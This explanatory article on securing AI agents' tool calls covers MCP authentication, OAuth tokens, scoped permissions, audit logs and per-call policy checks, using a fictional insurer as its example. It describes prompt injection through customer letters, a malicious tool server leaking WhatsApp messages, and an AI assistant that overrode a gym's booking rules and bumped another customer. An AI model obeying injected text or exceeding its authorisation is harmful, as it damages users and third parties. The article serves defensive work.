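# Layered security controls for tool-using AI agents: authentication, scoped permissions, audit and validation

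## What happens when an AI agent calls a tool?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. A tool is an operation that another program, called a tool server, offers and runs on request, such as looking up a record, writing a file or sending an email. A language model on its own produces only text, but tool calls allow that text to change records and spend money. Four controls protect these calls: authentication of the caller, permissions limited in scope, validation of inputs, and an audit log.

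Authentication, scoped permissions, audit and validation all predate AI agents. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), agents change who is involved: the user who makes the request, the model that picks the action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that acts may all be different parties. A check that works between two of them can miss what happened between two others.

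Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) treats it as the de facto standard for connecting AI services.

### The path of one call

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines the host as the application a person uses, such as a chat window or a code editor. The host holds the conversation, coordinates the model and enforces consent. It contains one or more clients, small components that each communicate with exactly one tool server.

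At a fictional insurer, support staff work through an AI agent that can call three tools on a customer-records server: `find_customer` looks up one record, `update_address` changes a record's address, and `export_customers` writes the whole customer list to a file. After receiving a letter from a policyholder who has moved, a clerk asks the agent to change the address of customer 4182.

Before the clerk types anything, the client sends the server a `tools/list` message, and the server replies with a name, a plain-language description and an input schema for each tool. The schema specifies the arguments the tool takes and their types. The host merges the definitions from all its servers into one list, which the model receives together with the clerk's request.

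The model responds with a structured piece of text that names `update_address` and fills in the arguments. Nothing has happened to the record yet. The host intercepts this text, as the developer documentation of the Model Context Protocol explains, and routes it to the client for the right server. The host can also stop here and ask the clerk to approve. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends, without requiring it, that a person always be able to refuse a call. The client then sends a message like this one:

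```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "update_address",
    "arguments": {
      "customer_id": 4182,
      "address": "12 Mill Lane, Leeds"
    }
  }
}
```

Every request also carries some metadata that the listing omits: the protocol version, the client's capabilities, and the name and version of the client software. None of this metadata identifies the clerk, and even the software's name is unverified because the client supplies it. To identify who is making the request, the server needs a credential sent with the message, usually an access token, which shows what access its holder has.

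The records server checks the arguments and sends a request to the insurer's customer database under its own account, without identifying the clerk. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* that the systems behind a tool server authorize requests by the server's identity alone and have no information about which agent made the call or why. The records server's account must be able to change any customer's address, because any clerk might request a change for any customer. Differences between clerks' rights therefore have to be enforced in the tool server or in front of it.

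When an AI agent calls a tool, the server often runs the operation without checking whether that caller is authorized. Huang and colleagues looked in 6,137 MCP servers for a check between an incoming call and the sensitive operation it triggers. In 2,846 of them (46.4%), authorization was missing, or the server had obtained it once and reused it for later calls. Reuse does little harm on a server that only one program can reach, so probably not all of those servers are open to attack. On a server that many agents share, reuse lets one caller act on a permission that someone else obtained.

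The response returns along the same path. The database confirms the change, the server wraps the confirmation in a result message, the client passes it to the host, and the host adds it to the text the model reads. The model then writes the clerk a sentence saying the address is up to date. If the server had rejected an argument, it would have returned an explanation of the error, which the specification recommends passing to the model so that it can correct the call and try again.

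The conversation stays with the host. By design, a server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to inspect other servers. The records server receives the tool's name, the number 4182 and the new address, but not the clerk's sentence or the policyholder's letter. This keeps private material from spreading, but it also means the server cannot check whether a call matches what the clerk wanted.

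### Local and remote servers

A host can start a tool server on its own machine. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies that the client launches the server as a subprocess, writes messages to its standard input and reads replies from its standard output. These are the plain text channels that an operating system gives every program. Developers call this kind of server a local server, and it typically serves one client.

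A remote server runs independently, often on another company's machines, and serves many clients at once. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), clients send each message to a single web address as a separate HTTP POST, the type of request a browser sends when someone submits a form. Local and remote servers receive messages differently, but Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) gives the messages the same meaning on both, so the call to `update_address` would look the same on either.

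However, the way a call is delivered determines who can make it. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a stdio server inside the same trust boundary as its host, but treats a server on the network as needing the authentication, access control and transport security of any web application. A stdio server can assume that the program at the other end of the channel started it, while a remote server must identify the caller from the request alone, and anyone who finds its address can send one. The insurer's records server is remote because many clerks share one database.

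Without restrictions, a local server may have broad access to the machine it runs on, so the NSA advises running tools in a sandbox and denying them access to files and networks they do not need. A local server can also listen over HTTP instead of standard input, which lets a malicious website try to reach it through the user's browser by manipulating domain names, an attack called DNS rebinding. The protocol requires HTTP servers to check the header that shows which site a browser request came from, and recommends that local ones accept connections only from the same machine.

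A recent change to MCP affects all the controls. Earlier versions opened each connection with a handshake, after which a remote server could keep a session. The July 2026 revision removed both, as Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records, so every request must now be self-contained. A server can no longer rely on the protocol to link a request to a caller it checked earlier. However, it can tailor its list of tools to the credential on each request. For example, the insurer's server could omit `export_customers` from the list it returns to a clerk's agent.

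### The four controls

Authentication establishes which principal is making a request. A principal is any person, organisation, agent or service whose authority a system can represent, limit and record. In the insurer example, the clerk, the insurer, the support agent and the records server are all principals. When the clerk asks the agent to change an address, some of the clerk's authority passes to the agent, which is called delegation. Remote MCP servers usually handle delegation with OAuth 2.1, a draft internet standard for giving a program limited access on a user's behalf.

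After the server authenticates a principal, scoped permissions limit what that principal may do. A scope is a named permission attached to an access token. The clerk's agent might have scopes for reading and changing single records but not for exporting the list.

Before the server executes a call, input validation checks the form and content of its arguments. The customer number must be a number and belong to a customer, and the address field must hold an address, not a database command.

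An audit log records who called which tool, for whom, with what arguments and with what result. If customer 4182 complains in the spring that no post has arrived, the insurer can look up the change and trace it to the agent and the clerk.

Authentication is separate from authorization, which is the decision whether a principal may perform a requested action, though people often confuse the two. Either can fail while the other succeeds. Even if the records server has established beyond doubt that a request comes from the support agent on behalf of a particular clerk, it should still refuse if the request is for `export_customers`. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues call authentication necessary but insufficient. The same distinction applies to identifiers that servers hand out. If an export takes an hour and the server returns a job number for collecting the file, knowing that number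 should not entitle anyone to the file. The Model Context Protocol advises servers to check on every call that the caller is authorized to use such an identifier.

The MCP specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs and have proper access controls, but it only recommends authenticating HTTP connections and having clients log tool use. It is odd to require access controls without requiring authentication, because a server must know who is asking before it can give users different permissions. Even the required controls depend on the server's developer to implement them. The NSA quotes the protocol's own documentation as saying that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

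### Confused deputies and injected instructions

Some failures occur even when every party is who it claims to be. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes one at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run a compiler there and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, and the operators had given it permission to write files in its own directory so that it could save them. That directory also held the company's billing file. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

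According to Hardy, the code that wrote the output was correct until the operators gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler then acted with both the user's authority and its own, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that is led in this way to use its own authority for someone who lacks it. The insurer's records server is open to the same mistake. Its database account can change every record, so if the server does not check whose authority a request relies on, a clerk with rights over one branch's customer records can change another branch's records.

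Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. A model receives its instructions and data as one run of text, so anyone who can add to that text may be able to direct the model. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, gives the example of a phishing email whose hidden instructions cause an email-monitoring agent to download malware. At the insurer, the injected text could be in a note in a customer's file or in the policyholder's letter.

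Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content gets the agent to act with the user's authority. The comparison fits the outcome, since the writer of the text never had that authority, but it fits the cause less well. Tymshare's compiler did exactly what its code specified, and a better permission system would have stopped it, whereas a model under injection has misidentified whose instructions it is following.

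### Five sources of trouble

If the insurer's records server requires no authentication, an anonymous outsider who finds it on the internet can call its tools. Zhou and colleagues identified 7,973 live remote MCP servers, of which 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data or functions, so the percentage overstates the damage. But one was a real company's customer-records system, meant for internal use, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

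Someone using a stolen token is harder to spot, because the server accepts their calls and the audit log attributes them to the support agent. Agents prove who they are with secret keys or tokens, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that thieves get hold of these when organisations leave them unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or store them badly. The harm a thief can do depends on what the token permits.

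A legitimate agent misled by injected text still presents a genuine token from the right machine, so it passes authentication. If the injected instruction is to export data, the scope check will block the call because the agent lacks that permission. But sending customer 4182's post to a different street takes only the tool and permission that the clerk's own request requires, so the scope check will allow it.

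A tool server can itself be malicious. Suppose the insurer adds a third party's address-lookup service to the agent's tools. The protocol keeps that service separate from the records server, but the model reads the tool descriptions of both. The NSA recounts a demonstration in which researchers exploited this with WhatsApp. They connected a malicious server to a client that already used a trusted WhatsApp server, and the malicious server's tool descriptions led the client to disclose the user's messages without notice or approval. The descriptions were harmless at installation and changed after the second use, so an initial review would have found nothing. Checks inside the records server offer little protection against this kind of attack, because the requests come from its usual client.

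Finally, an agent can make a mistake without an attacker's involvement. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which an AI assistant, working for a gym member in Australia, altered a booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The user had wanted the bookings but had not explicitly approved this way of getting them. At the insurer, the error could be as small as writing 4128 instead of 4182. If both customers exist, the call still comes from the right agent, falls within its permissions and passes a check on the form of its arguments, but the wrong person's post goes to Mill Lane.

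## How does a tool server know who is calling?

A remote tool server identifies its callers by a credential in the message or in the connection that carries it. Many servers require no credential, while others require a static key or an OAuth access token. Companies also use workload identity to authenticate their own programs to each other, and this method suits agents that run in a data centre.

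### What each credential proves

Without authentication, a request proves only that the sender can reach the server's address. That is acceptable for a server offering weather forecasts, but not for one holding customer records.

A static key is a long random string that the server's operator issues in advance and the client sends with every request. The right key proves that the sender has a copy of it. If the insurer puts one key into every clerk's agent, the records server can distinguish the insurer's agents from outsiders, but not one clerk from another, and cutting off a single clerk requires replacing everyone's key. Separate keys would solve both problems, but someone would have to create them, hand them out and cancel them when people leave. Zhou and colleagues associate static keys with single-user or manually configured servers. They provide no standard way for a user to log in,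 give consent and link an account.

An OAuth access token comes from an authorization server, a program that logs users in and records what they approve. A valid token shows that the authorization server granted a particular client certain access for a limited time, usually on behalf of a particular user. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, so a valid token alone does not show that the sender is the client that received it.

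Workload identity identifies a running program instead of a person. The best-known standard is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. It gives each program a name, such as `spiffe://insurer.example/support-agent`, and a short-lived cryptographic document to prove it. Before issuing the document, the platform checks facts about the process, such as the machine it runs on and the system account it runs under. If the document is a certificate, the program must also prove that it holds the matching private key, so a copied certificate is useless by itself. SPIFFE would identify which of the insurer's programs was calling the records server, but not which clerk the program was working for. MCP's authorization rules don't build on SPIFFE, so a company that wants it has to add it.

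Under MCP, local servers should skip the OAuth flow and instead take any credentials they need from their environment, the settings a program receives when it starts.

### How a client gets a token

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, part of the July 2026 revision, divides the work among three programs. The client requests a token from the authorization server, which logs the user in and issues the token. The client then presents the token to the tool server, which checks it and does not need to issue tokens itself. One company may run all three programs, or a different company may run each.

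Suppose the insurer's support agent is a desktop application that has never contacted the records server. The records server is at `records.insurer.example`, and the insurer's login system, at `login.insurer.example`, acts as the authorization server. The client sends its request without a token, and the records server refuses it:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata="https://records.insurer.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
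```

The status code 401 means that the request needs a valid credential. The header gives the address of a document listing the authorization servers whose tokens the records server accepts. A server may instead omit this address from the header and publish the document at a standard location that clients check. Because the document identifies the authorization server, nobody has to configure the client in advance. However, the client must already be connected to the right tool server, because a malicious one can list any authorization server.

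Next, the client fetches a description of the authorization server, which lists the addresses for logging in and collecting tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the issuer name in this description to be identical to the one the client used to find it. If a description at an attacker's address names `login.insurer.example` as its issuer, the client must reject it. The client then stores the verified issuer name for a later check.

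### Registering the client

The authorization server needs a client ID, which identifies the application requesting access, and a redirect URI, which is the address where the server sends the user's browser after login. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) describes three ways to get a client ID.

With pre-registration, someone enters the client's details at the authorization server beforehand, so the ID refers to an entry a person made deliberately. This would suit the insurer, which runs both sides.

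MCP recommends Client ID Metadata Documents for clients and servers that have no prior relationship, which is the most common case. The client's developer publishes a small file containing the application's name and redirect URIs, and the file's web address serves as the client ID. The authorization server fetches the file, checks that the client ID inside matches the address exactly, and compares the redirect URI in the request with those in the file. This ties the client's name to a web domain, since only someone who controls the domain can change the file.

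Control of the domain proves less for desktop applications. They usually receive the login result at `localhost`, which refers to the machine they run on, and another program on that machine may be able to use the same address and public ID. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* states that metadata documents cannot prevent this by themselves, and requires the authorization server to show the user the hostname of the redirect URI. A client hosted in a data centre can give stronger proof of its identity by signing its token requests with a private key, which the protocol allows but does not require.

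In Dynamic Client Registration, the client sends a description of itself to the authorization server and receives a new ID. Unless the authorization server adds its own checks, the ID is tied only to that description. The July 2026 revision deprecated this method, but clients can still use it with authorization servers that do not support metadata documents.

An ID from pre-registration or dynamic registration is valid only at the authorization server that issued it. The client must store it under that server's issuer name and must not use it elsewhere. A metadata document ID works with any authorization server, because they can all look up the same file.

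None of these methods necessarily identifies a particular running agent. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) points out that a metadata document identifies the client but doesn't authenticate a specific agent instance. If fifty clerks run the same desktop application, all fifty copies can share a client ID.

### Protecting the login

The client now opens the clerk's browser at the login system, where the clerk logs in and approves the access. The login system sends back a short-lived authorization code, which the client exchanges for a token over a direct connection, so the token is never put in the browser.

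Someone could intercept the code on its way through the browser. A web application can protect the exchange with a permanent password kept on its own servers, but a desktop application cannot, because anyone who installs it can extract the password. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) uses a new secret for each login instead. The client generates a random string *v*, called the verifier, and sends only a challenge *c* with the login request:

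c = BASE64URL(SHA-256(v))

SHA-256 is a hash function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and BASE64URL writes the result in characters that are safe in a web address. The authorization server stores *c* with the code it issues. When the client redeems the code, it also sends *v*, and the server recomputes the hash and compares it with *c*. A thief who has seen both the code and *c* cannot work out *v*.

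PKCE ties the token request to the earlier login request. It does not show which program started the login, since any program can generate its own verifier. The client must refuse to continue if the authorization server's description does not list PKCE support.

The client also names the tool server it wants the token for, in a field called the resource parameter. It includes `https://records.insurer.example` in both the login request and the token request, and the authorization server records that address in the token as its audience. The insurer's login system probably issues tokens for payroll and email too. Without an audience, a compromised server that received a clerk's token could present it to any of the others. The client must send the parameter even if the authorization server does not support it, but then the token is not restricted to the records server.

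An authorization server can include its issuer name with the code, in a field called `iss`. Before redeeming the code, the client must compare this name character by character with the one it stored earlier. This check guards against a mix-up attack, in which someone who controls one authorization server gets the client to send that server a code from another, honest one. These attacks are more common when one client deals with many servers, as is usual in MCP (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Authorization servers should include the field but do not have to. If a server neither sends it nor advertises support for it, the client proceeds without the check. The protocol's maintainers expect to make the field compulsory in a future revision.

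### The tool server's own check

The client exchanges the code for an access token and repeats its original request, now with the token in a header. The clerk's change of address would begin like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: records.insurer.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOiJSUzI1NiIs...
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: update_address
```

The records server must confirm that the token is valid, has not expired and names that server as its audience. If any of these checks fails, the server responds with another 401. The resource parameter protects nothing unless the server checks the audience, because a server that skips this check will accept a token meant for payroll. The client sends the token with every request, and the server must not forward the token to the systems behind it.

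Anyone who steals an access token can use it, so MCP recommends that authorization servers issue short-lived ones. The client may also receive a refresh token, which lasts longer and can be exchanged for new access tokens without another login. If the client cannot keep a secret, as with a desktop application, the authorization server must replace the refresh token regularly so that old copies stop working.

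### From no rules to optional rules

MCP's first revision, released in November 2024, left authentication and authorization out of the core specification and let clients and servers agree on their own methods (Model Context Protocol, 2024). Zhou and colleagues connect this omission with the protocol's origins as a tool for linking programs on one machine.

The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol added a framework based on OAuth 2.1. Its main example used a tool server that was also its own authorization server (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The revision allowed separate authorization servers, but a developer who copied the example would have had to build a login system as well as the tools. In June 2025, the protocol reclassified tool servers as OAuth resource servers, which only check tokens and are "no longer responsible for issuing access tokens or handling user authentication"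 (Parecki, 2025). It also required clients to use the resource parameter.

The November 2025 revision recommended Client ID Metadata Documents. The July 2026 revision deprecated dynamic registration, tied client credentials to their issuer and required clients to check the `iss` field whenever it is present. Tabata (2026) observes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that all the July changes apply established OAuth practice to clients that deal with many servers across different organisations.

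A server that complied fully with the MCP specification in April 2025 could fall short of the rules adopted in June. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that servers from the protocol's first year probably rely on assumptions that are no longer part of the specification.

Authorization is still optional in MCP. The July 2026 text keeps the March 2025 sentence, "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations." Some accounts wrongly describe it as mandatory. Practical DevSecOps' *What is OAuth 2.1 for MCP?* says MCP mandates OAuth 2.1 for every remote server using its current HTTP transport, and Trilogy AI's *MCP Grows Up* also calls it mandatory for remote servers. Zhou and colleagues describe the March 2025 framework as mandatory.

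The mistake is easy to make because the framework contains many requirements. PKCE, the resource parameter and the audience check are all compulsory, but only for developers who adopt the framework. The specification recommends the framework for HTTP servers that support authorization but does not require it, so relying on a static key goes against a recommendation but breaks no rule. Dhamsania makes the opposite mistake in writing that MCP never standardised how callers prove who they are. MCP has had a standard, optional method since March 2025.

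### What remote servers do in practice

Zhou and colleagues published the first measurement of authentication on remote MCP servers in May 2026. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines on the internet, for signs of MCP and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They then sent each one the handshake message that opened an MCP connection at the time, and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. Two researchers reviewed a random sample of 100 and found only one that was not an MCP server.

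Of the servers found, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 2,312 (29.00%) used static keys or tokens, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. These percentages describe only publicly indexed remote servers, because the two search engines miss servers on private networks and may miss those behind firewalls or content delivery networks.

The researchers also tested 119 of the OAuth servers in depth. They started with the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration, because they needed to register a client automatically. They removed 387 duplicates and 32 servers that required no authentication. They could not test another 573, of which 316 had strict enterprise access controls, 207 failed to connect or run properly, and 50 did not actually support dynamic registration. They also excluded seven that returned a login result without any user action.

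They connected to the remaining 119 servers with a widely used coding assistant, recorded the traffic and ran a program that looked for nine types of flaw. Some checks only examined the recorded messages, while others sent altered requests to see whether the server would accept them. The program raised 379 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 325 of them by hand. Every server had at least one flaw, and 39 had flaws in three or more of the study's four categories.

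| Category | What the checks failed to ensure | Servers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic client registration | That a new client is genuine and its redirect URI acceptable | 115 (96.6%) |
| Open client environments | That PKCE protects the login and the user sees where the code will go | 102 (85.7%) |
| Common OAuth errors | That redirect URIs match, replies belong to the right login and codes work only once | 34 (28.6%) |
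| Delegated authorization | That the same protections hold when the tool server connects to another service for the user | 18 (15.1%) |

Clients in "open client environments" run on machines their developers do not control, so they cannot keep a permanent secret. They depend on PKCE, yet 81 of the 119 servers accepted logins without it or with a weaker form of it. A client cannot make up for this, because the authorization server has to enforce PKCE.

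The finding that every server was flawed applies to about 5% of the OAuth servers in the study. The selection excluded every server that accepts only pre-registered clients or metadata documents, and servers with strict enterprise controls, which may well be better protected. The selection also affects the most common category of flaw, because a server without dynamic registration cannot have a dynamic registration flaw. The researchers chose the 1,118 servers because they advertised dynamic registration, so the fact that all of them did is not evidence that developers default to it, as the researchers suggest. Of all the OAuth servers they found, 46% advertised it, which is a more informative figure.

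The study's total of 325 also doesn't match its counts for the nine flaw types, which add up to 335, but the difference is too small to change the overall result. The researchers confirmed the flaws without taking over real accounts, and tested the full consequences only in controlled environments. Still, the flaws were serious enough to produce nine entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, seven of them for unrestricted client registration.

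The July 2026 revision deprecated the registration method behind most of those entries, but existing authorization servers can keep offering it. Deprecated features stay in the specification for at least twelve months.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) confirmed 640 servers during July 2026 and tested 414 of them. Of those 414, 91.8% had no OAuth authentication, though some of these may have used static keys. The comparable figure from the May count is 69.55%, which combines servers with no authentication and servers with static keys. The difference does not show that security got worse in two months, because Padilla drew on eleven sources, including software registries and code-sharing sites, and had a much smaller sample. The set of servers also changes quickly. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one round, 41.6% had disappeared by the next, about three days later.

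### What a valid token leaves out

Even when every check works, the token gives the tool server only part of the story. MCP does not prescribe what a token must look like inside. Many authorization servers issue signed tokens that the tool server can read, and the clerk's might contain these fields:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.insurer.example",
  "aud": "https://records.insurer.example",
  "sub": "clerk-27",
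  "client_id": "support-agent",
  "scope": "customers:read customers:update",
  "exp": 1796472000
}
```

The fields give the issuer, the audience, the user, the client, the permitted scopes and the expiry time. The records server can use them to attribute the change of address to clerk 27, acting through the support agent.

The support agent might hand the task to a second agent that specialises in correspondence. If the second agent uses the token it was given, that token identifies clerk 27 and the support agent, and the records server gets no sign that another program made the call. The second agent could instead get a token in its own name through OAuth's client credentials grant, which is meant for programs that act without a user. Model Context Protocol offers this grant as an extension. The new token would identify the second agent to the records server without identifying the clerk.

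The caller's identity can also be lost when the tool server connects to another service, as happens at the insurer's database. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 81 of the 119 servers connected to other services as clients themselves, under a separate authorization.

OAuth can record a longer chain of parties acting for a user. A 2020 standard for exchanging one token for another defines a field called `act`, which names the current acting party and can list earlier ones inside it. The earlier parties are included only as a history, and the standard forbids servers from basing access decisions on them. MCP's core authorization flow does not require the field, so a tool server cannot count on receiving it.

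The user's name in the token also doesn't prove that the user made the request. Model Context Protocol leaves each host application to authenticate its own users. If clerk 27 walks away from an unlocked computer and a colleague types a request, the records server still receives clerk 27's token. Dissanayaka notes that OAuth captures consent only once, when the user grants access, while the agent may make calls hundreds of steps later that the user never anticipated. The token shows that clerk 27 allowed the support agent to change customer records, but not that clerk 27 asked it to change customer 4182's address to 12 Mill Lane.

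## How can an agent's permissions be limited?

Clerk 27's token lets the support agent change any customer's record, although the clerk asked for a change to only one. This violates the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wrote that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Following the principle limits the damage from mistakes and attacks, but does not prevent them.

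Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent's task depends on what the user asks for, and can change with each request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where developers track their work. The agent only needs to open that page and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs permission to comment.

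Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that enterprise agents typically get a fixed set of credentials when they are configured, so during every task they have access to every tool their role might need.

### Five levels of control

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which least privilege can apply to an agent. For the clerk's request, the limits might look like this:

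| Level | What it limits | Limit for the change to customer 4182 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the model can see | The agent sees `find_customer` and `update_address`, but not `export_customers` |
| Invocation | Which tools the agent may call at this step | `update_address` becomes available only after `find_customer` has returned the record |
| Argument | Which values a call may contain | `customer_id` must be 4182 |
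| Data | How much a call returns | `find_customer` returns the name and address, but not the bank details |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | The correspondence agent can read record 4182, but not change it |

Hiding tools from the agent is the simplest of these limits, but it doesn't restrict how the agent uses the tools that remain. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, tested a defence in which a language model picks the tools a task needs and removes the rest before the agent starts. It stopped fewer attacks and prevented more legitimate work than rules that also covered arguments, because it could only allow every use of a tool or none. Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, repeat the selection at each step, so a tool can be available for one part of a task and not for the next.

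An argument limit would catch an agent that enters customer number 4128 instead of 4182, but not injected text that makes it send customer 4182's post to the wrong street, because the new address has to come from the letter and nobody can write a rule for it beforehand. A data limit can prevent disclosure, because an agent that never received the bank details cannot reveal them, whatever instructions it follows.

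### Scopes in the Model Context Protocol

The developer of an MCP server decides which scopes exist and which tools need them. The insurer's records server might have `customers:read`, `customers:update` and `customers:export`. When a client calls without a token, the server's 401 response should name the scopes the call needs, and the client should request only those. If the response names none, the client requests every scope in `scopes_supported`, a list that the server publishes. In Model Context Protocol, this list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic use. If a developer puts every scope in it, clients will request all of them at the first login.

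Later, the client may call a tool that its token does not cover. The server should then respond with status 403, which means that the token is valid but insufficient:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="customers:update",
                         resource_metadata="https://records.insurer.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
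```

A client working for a user should respond to a refused call with the step-up flow, in which it asks the authorization server for a new token with more scopes and then repeats the call. After a few failed attempts, it must treat the refusal as final. The server should name all the scopes a call needs in one response, so that the user does not face several requests for a single action. The server can also base the required scopes on the call's arguments, for example by requiring an extra scope to change an employee's own policy.

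The 403 response needs to name only the scopes for the current call. A client that requested those alone would get a token that no longer covered its earlier work. The protocol therefore has the client request the union of the scopes it asked for before and the scopes in the new response. Suppose a supervisor who is allowed to export the customer list uses the support agent one morning. Leaving out the repeated calls that succeed after each new token, the sequence is:

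| Call | Scopes in the token | Response | Scopes the client requests next |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_customer` | No token | 401, needs read | Read |
| `update_address` | Read | 403, needs update | Read, update |
| `export_customers` | Read, update | 403, needs export | Read, update, export |
| `find_customer` | Read, update, export | Success | None |

By the last call, the supervisor is looking up one customer with a token that can export the whole customer list. If a note in that customer's file contains an injected instruction to export the list, the scope check will allow the export. At the start of the morning, the same export request would have led to a 403 and a new authorization request.

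The step-up flow adds scopes but has no step for giving them up when a task ends. Short token lifetimes do not solve this if the client has a refresh token, because the replacement token normally covers the same scopes. The insurer could configure its login system to grant `customers:export` for only a few minutes, or build its client to start each task with a new, narrower token, but the protocol does not require either measure.

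A single scope can also be much broader than a task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) traces this to the design of OAuth, in which a scope covers an operator, such as "update an address", rather than an operation, such as "update the address of customer 4182 to 12 Mill Lane". Every action that the scope permits looks the same to the server.

Sometimes there is no single narrowest scope. Google publishes the scopes for every method of 517 of its APIs. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that where a method lists several scopes, any one is enough and the developer decides which to use. Suppose the insurer's server accepted either `customers:read` or `leeds-branch:manage` for looking up customer 4182. The first scope covers more customers, while the second allows more kinds of action. Neither is narrower overall, so someone has to decide which excess matters more.

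### Permissions finer than a scope

OAuth has an extension for describing a permission in more detail, called Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396). The client sends a structured description instead of, or alongside, a scope name. For the clerk's request it could be:

```json
{
  "type": "customer_record",
  "locations": ["https://records.insurer.example"],
  "actions": ["update_address"],
  "identifier": "4182"
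}
```

The login system could show this description to the clerk for approval, and the records server could refuse a call for any other customer. However, something has to turn the clerk's sentence into the description. Surapani and colleagues regard that translation, rather than the token format, as the unsolved part. If the agent's own model writes the description after reading the policyholder's letter, text injected into the letter can affect both the permission and the call.

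Token exchange (RFC 8693) is useful when an agent passes work to another agent. The support agent presents the clerk's token to the authorization server and receives a new token for the correspondence agent. The new token can have fewer scopes. The authorization server has to take part in every exchange and decide how much authority the new token should carry, because the standard doesn't specify this. MCP's core authorization rules don't build on either extension, so the insurer would have to add them itself.

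Macaroons are tokens that a holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. The issuer has a secret key *K* and computes a signature from the token's identifier using HMAC, a function whose output nobody can produce without the key:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

To narrow the token, its holder adds a condition *c₁*, called a caveat, and uses the old signature as the key for a new one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

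The holder passes on the identifier, the caveat and *s₁*, but not *s₀*. The recipient can add a caveat *c₂* in the same way. It cannot remove *c₁*, because it would need *s₀*, which it cannot compute from *s₁*. When the records server receives the token, it uses *K* to recompute the chain and then checks that the call meets every caveat.

The support agent could take a macaroon for changing addresses, add the restrictions "customer 4182 only" and "before 5 p.m. today", and give it to the correspondence agent. If injected text misled the correspondence agent, the token still wouldn't work for other customers. An agent can narrow a Biscuit token in the same way, but Biscuit tokens use public-key signatures, so a server can check them without holding the issuer's secret.

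This protection depends on the server understanding the caveats and the agent adding them, and the cryptography guarantees neither. Agents and tool servers have no common vocabulary for caveats yet, and a careless holder can pass on a macaroon unchanged. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for agents that work across companies, requires a delegated agent's permissions to be a strict subset of the delegator's. An agent could therefore not pass on all its permissions, even when the task required it.

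### Checking each call

Several research systems put a separate program between the agent and its tools, so that limits apply even when the tokens are broad. Progent, which Shi and colleagues built, compares every call with a list of rules before the tool runs. For the clerk's request, the rules might be:

```text
allow find_customer   when customer_id = 4182
allow update_address  when customer_id = 4182
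```

Progent blocks any tool call that matches no rule and sends the model an explanation so the model can continue the task another way. Ordinary code checks each call against the rules, so injected text cannot influence the check.

Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model writes them from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. Some requests don't contain enough information to write all the rules in advance. If the clerk had written "deal with this morning's letter", the customer number would be unknown until the agent opened the letter. The model therefore proposes new rules as it reads the results, which may include text written by an attacker.

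To control these updates, Progent compares the old rules with the new ones. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that a list of rules P allows. A proposed list P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

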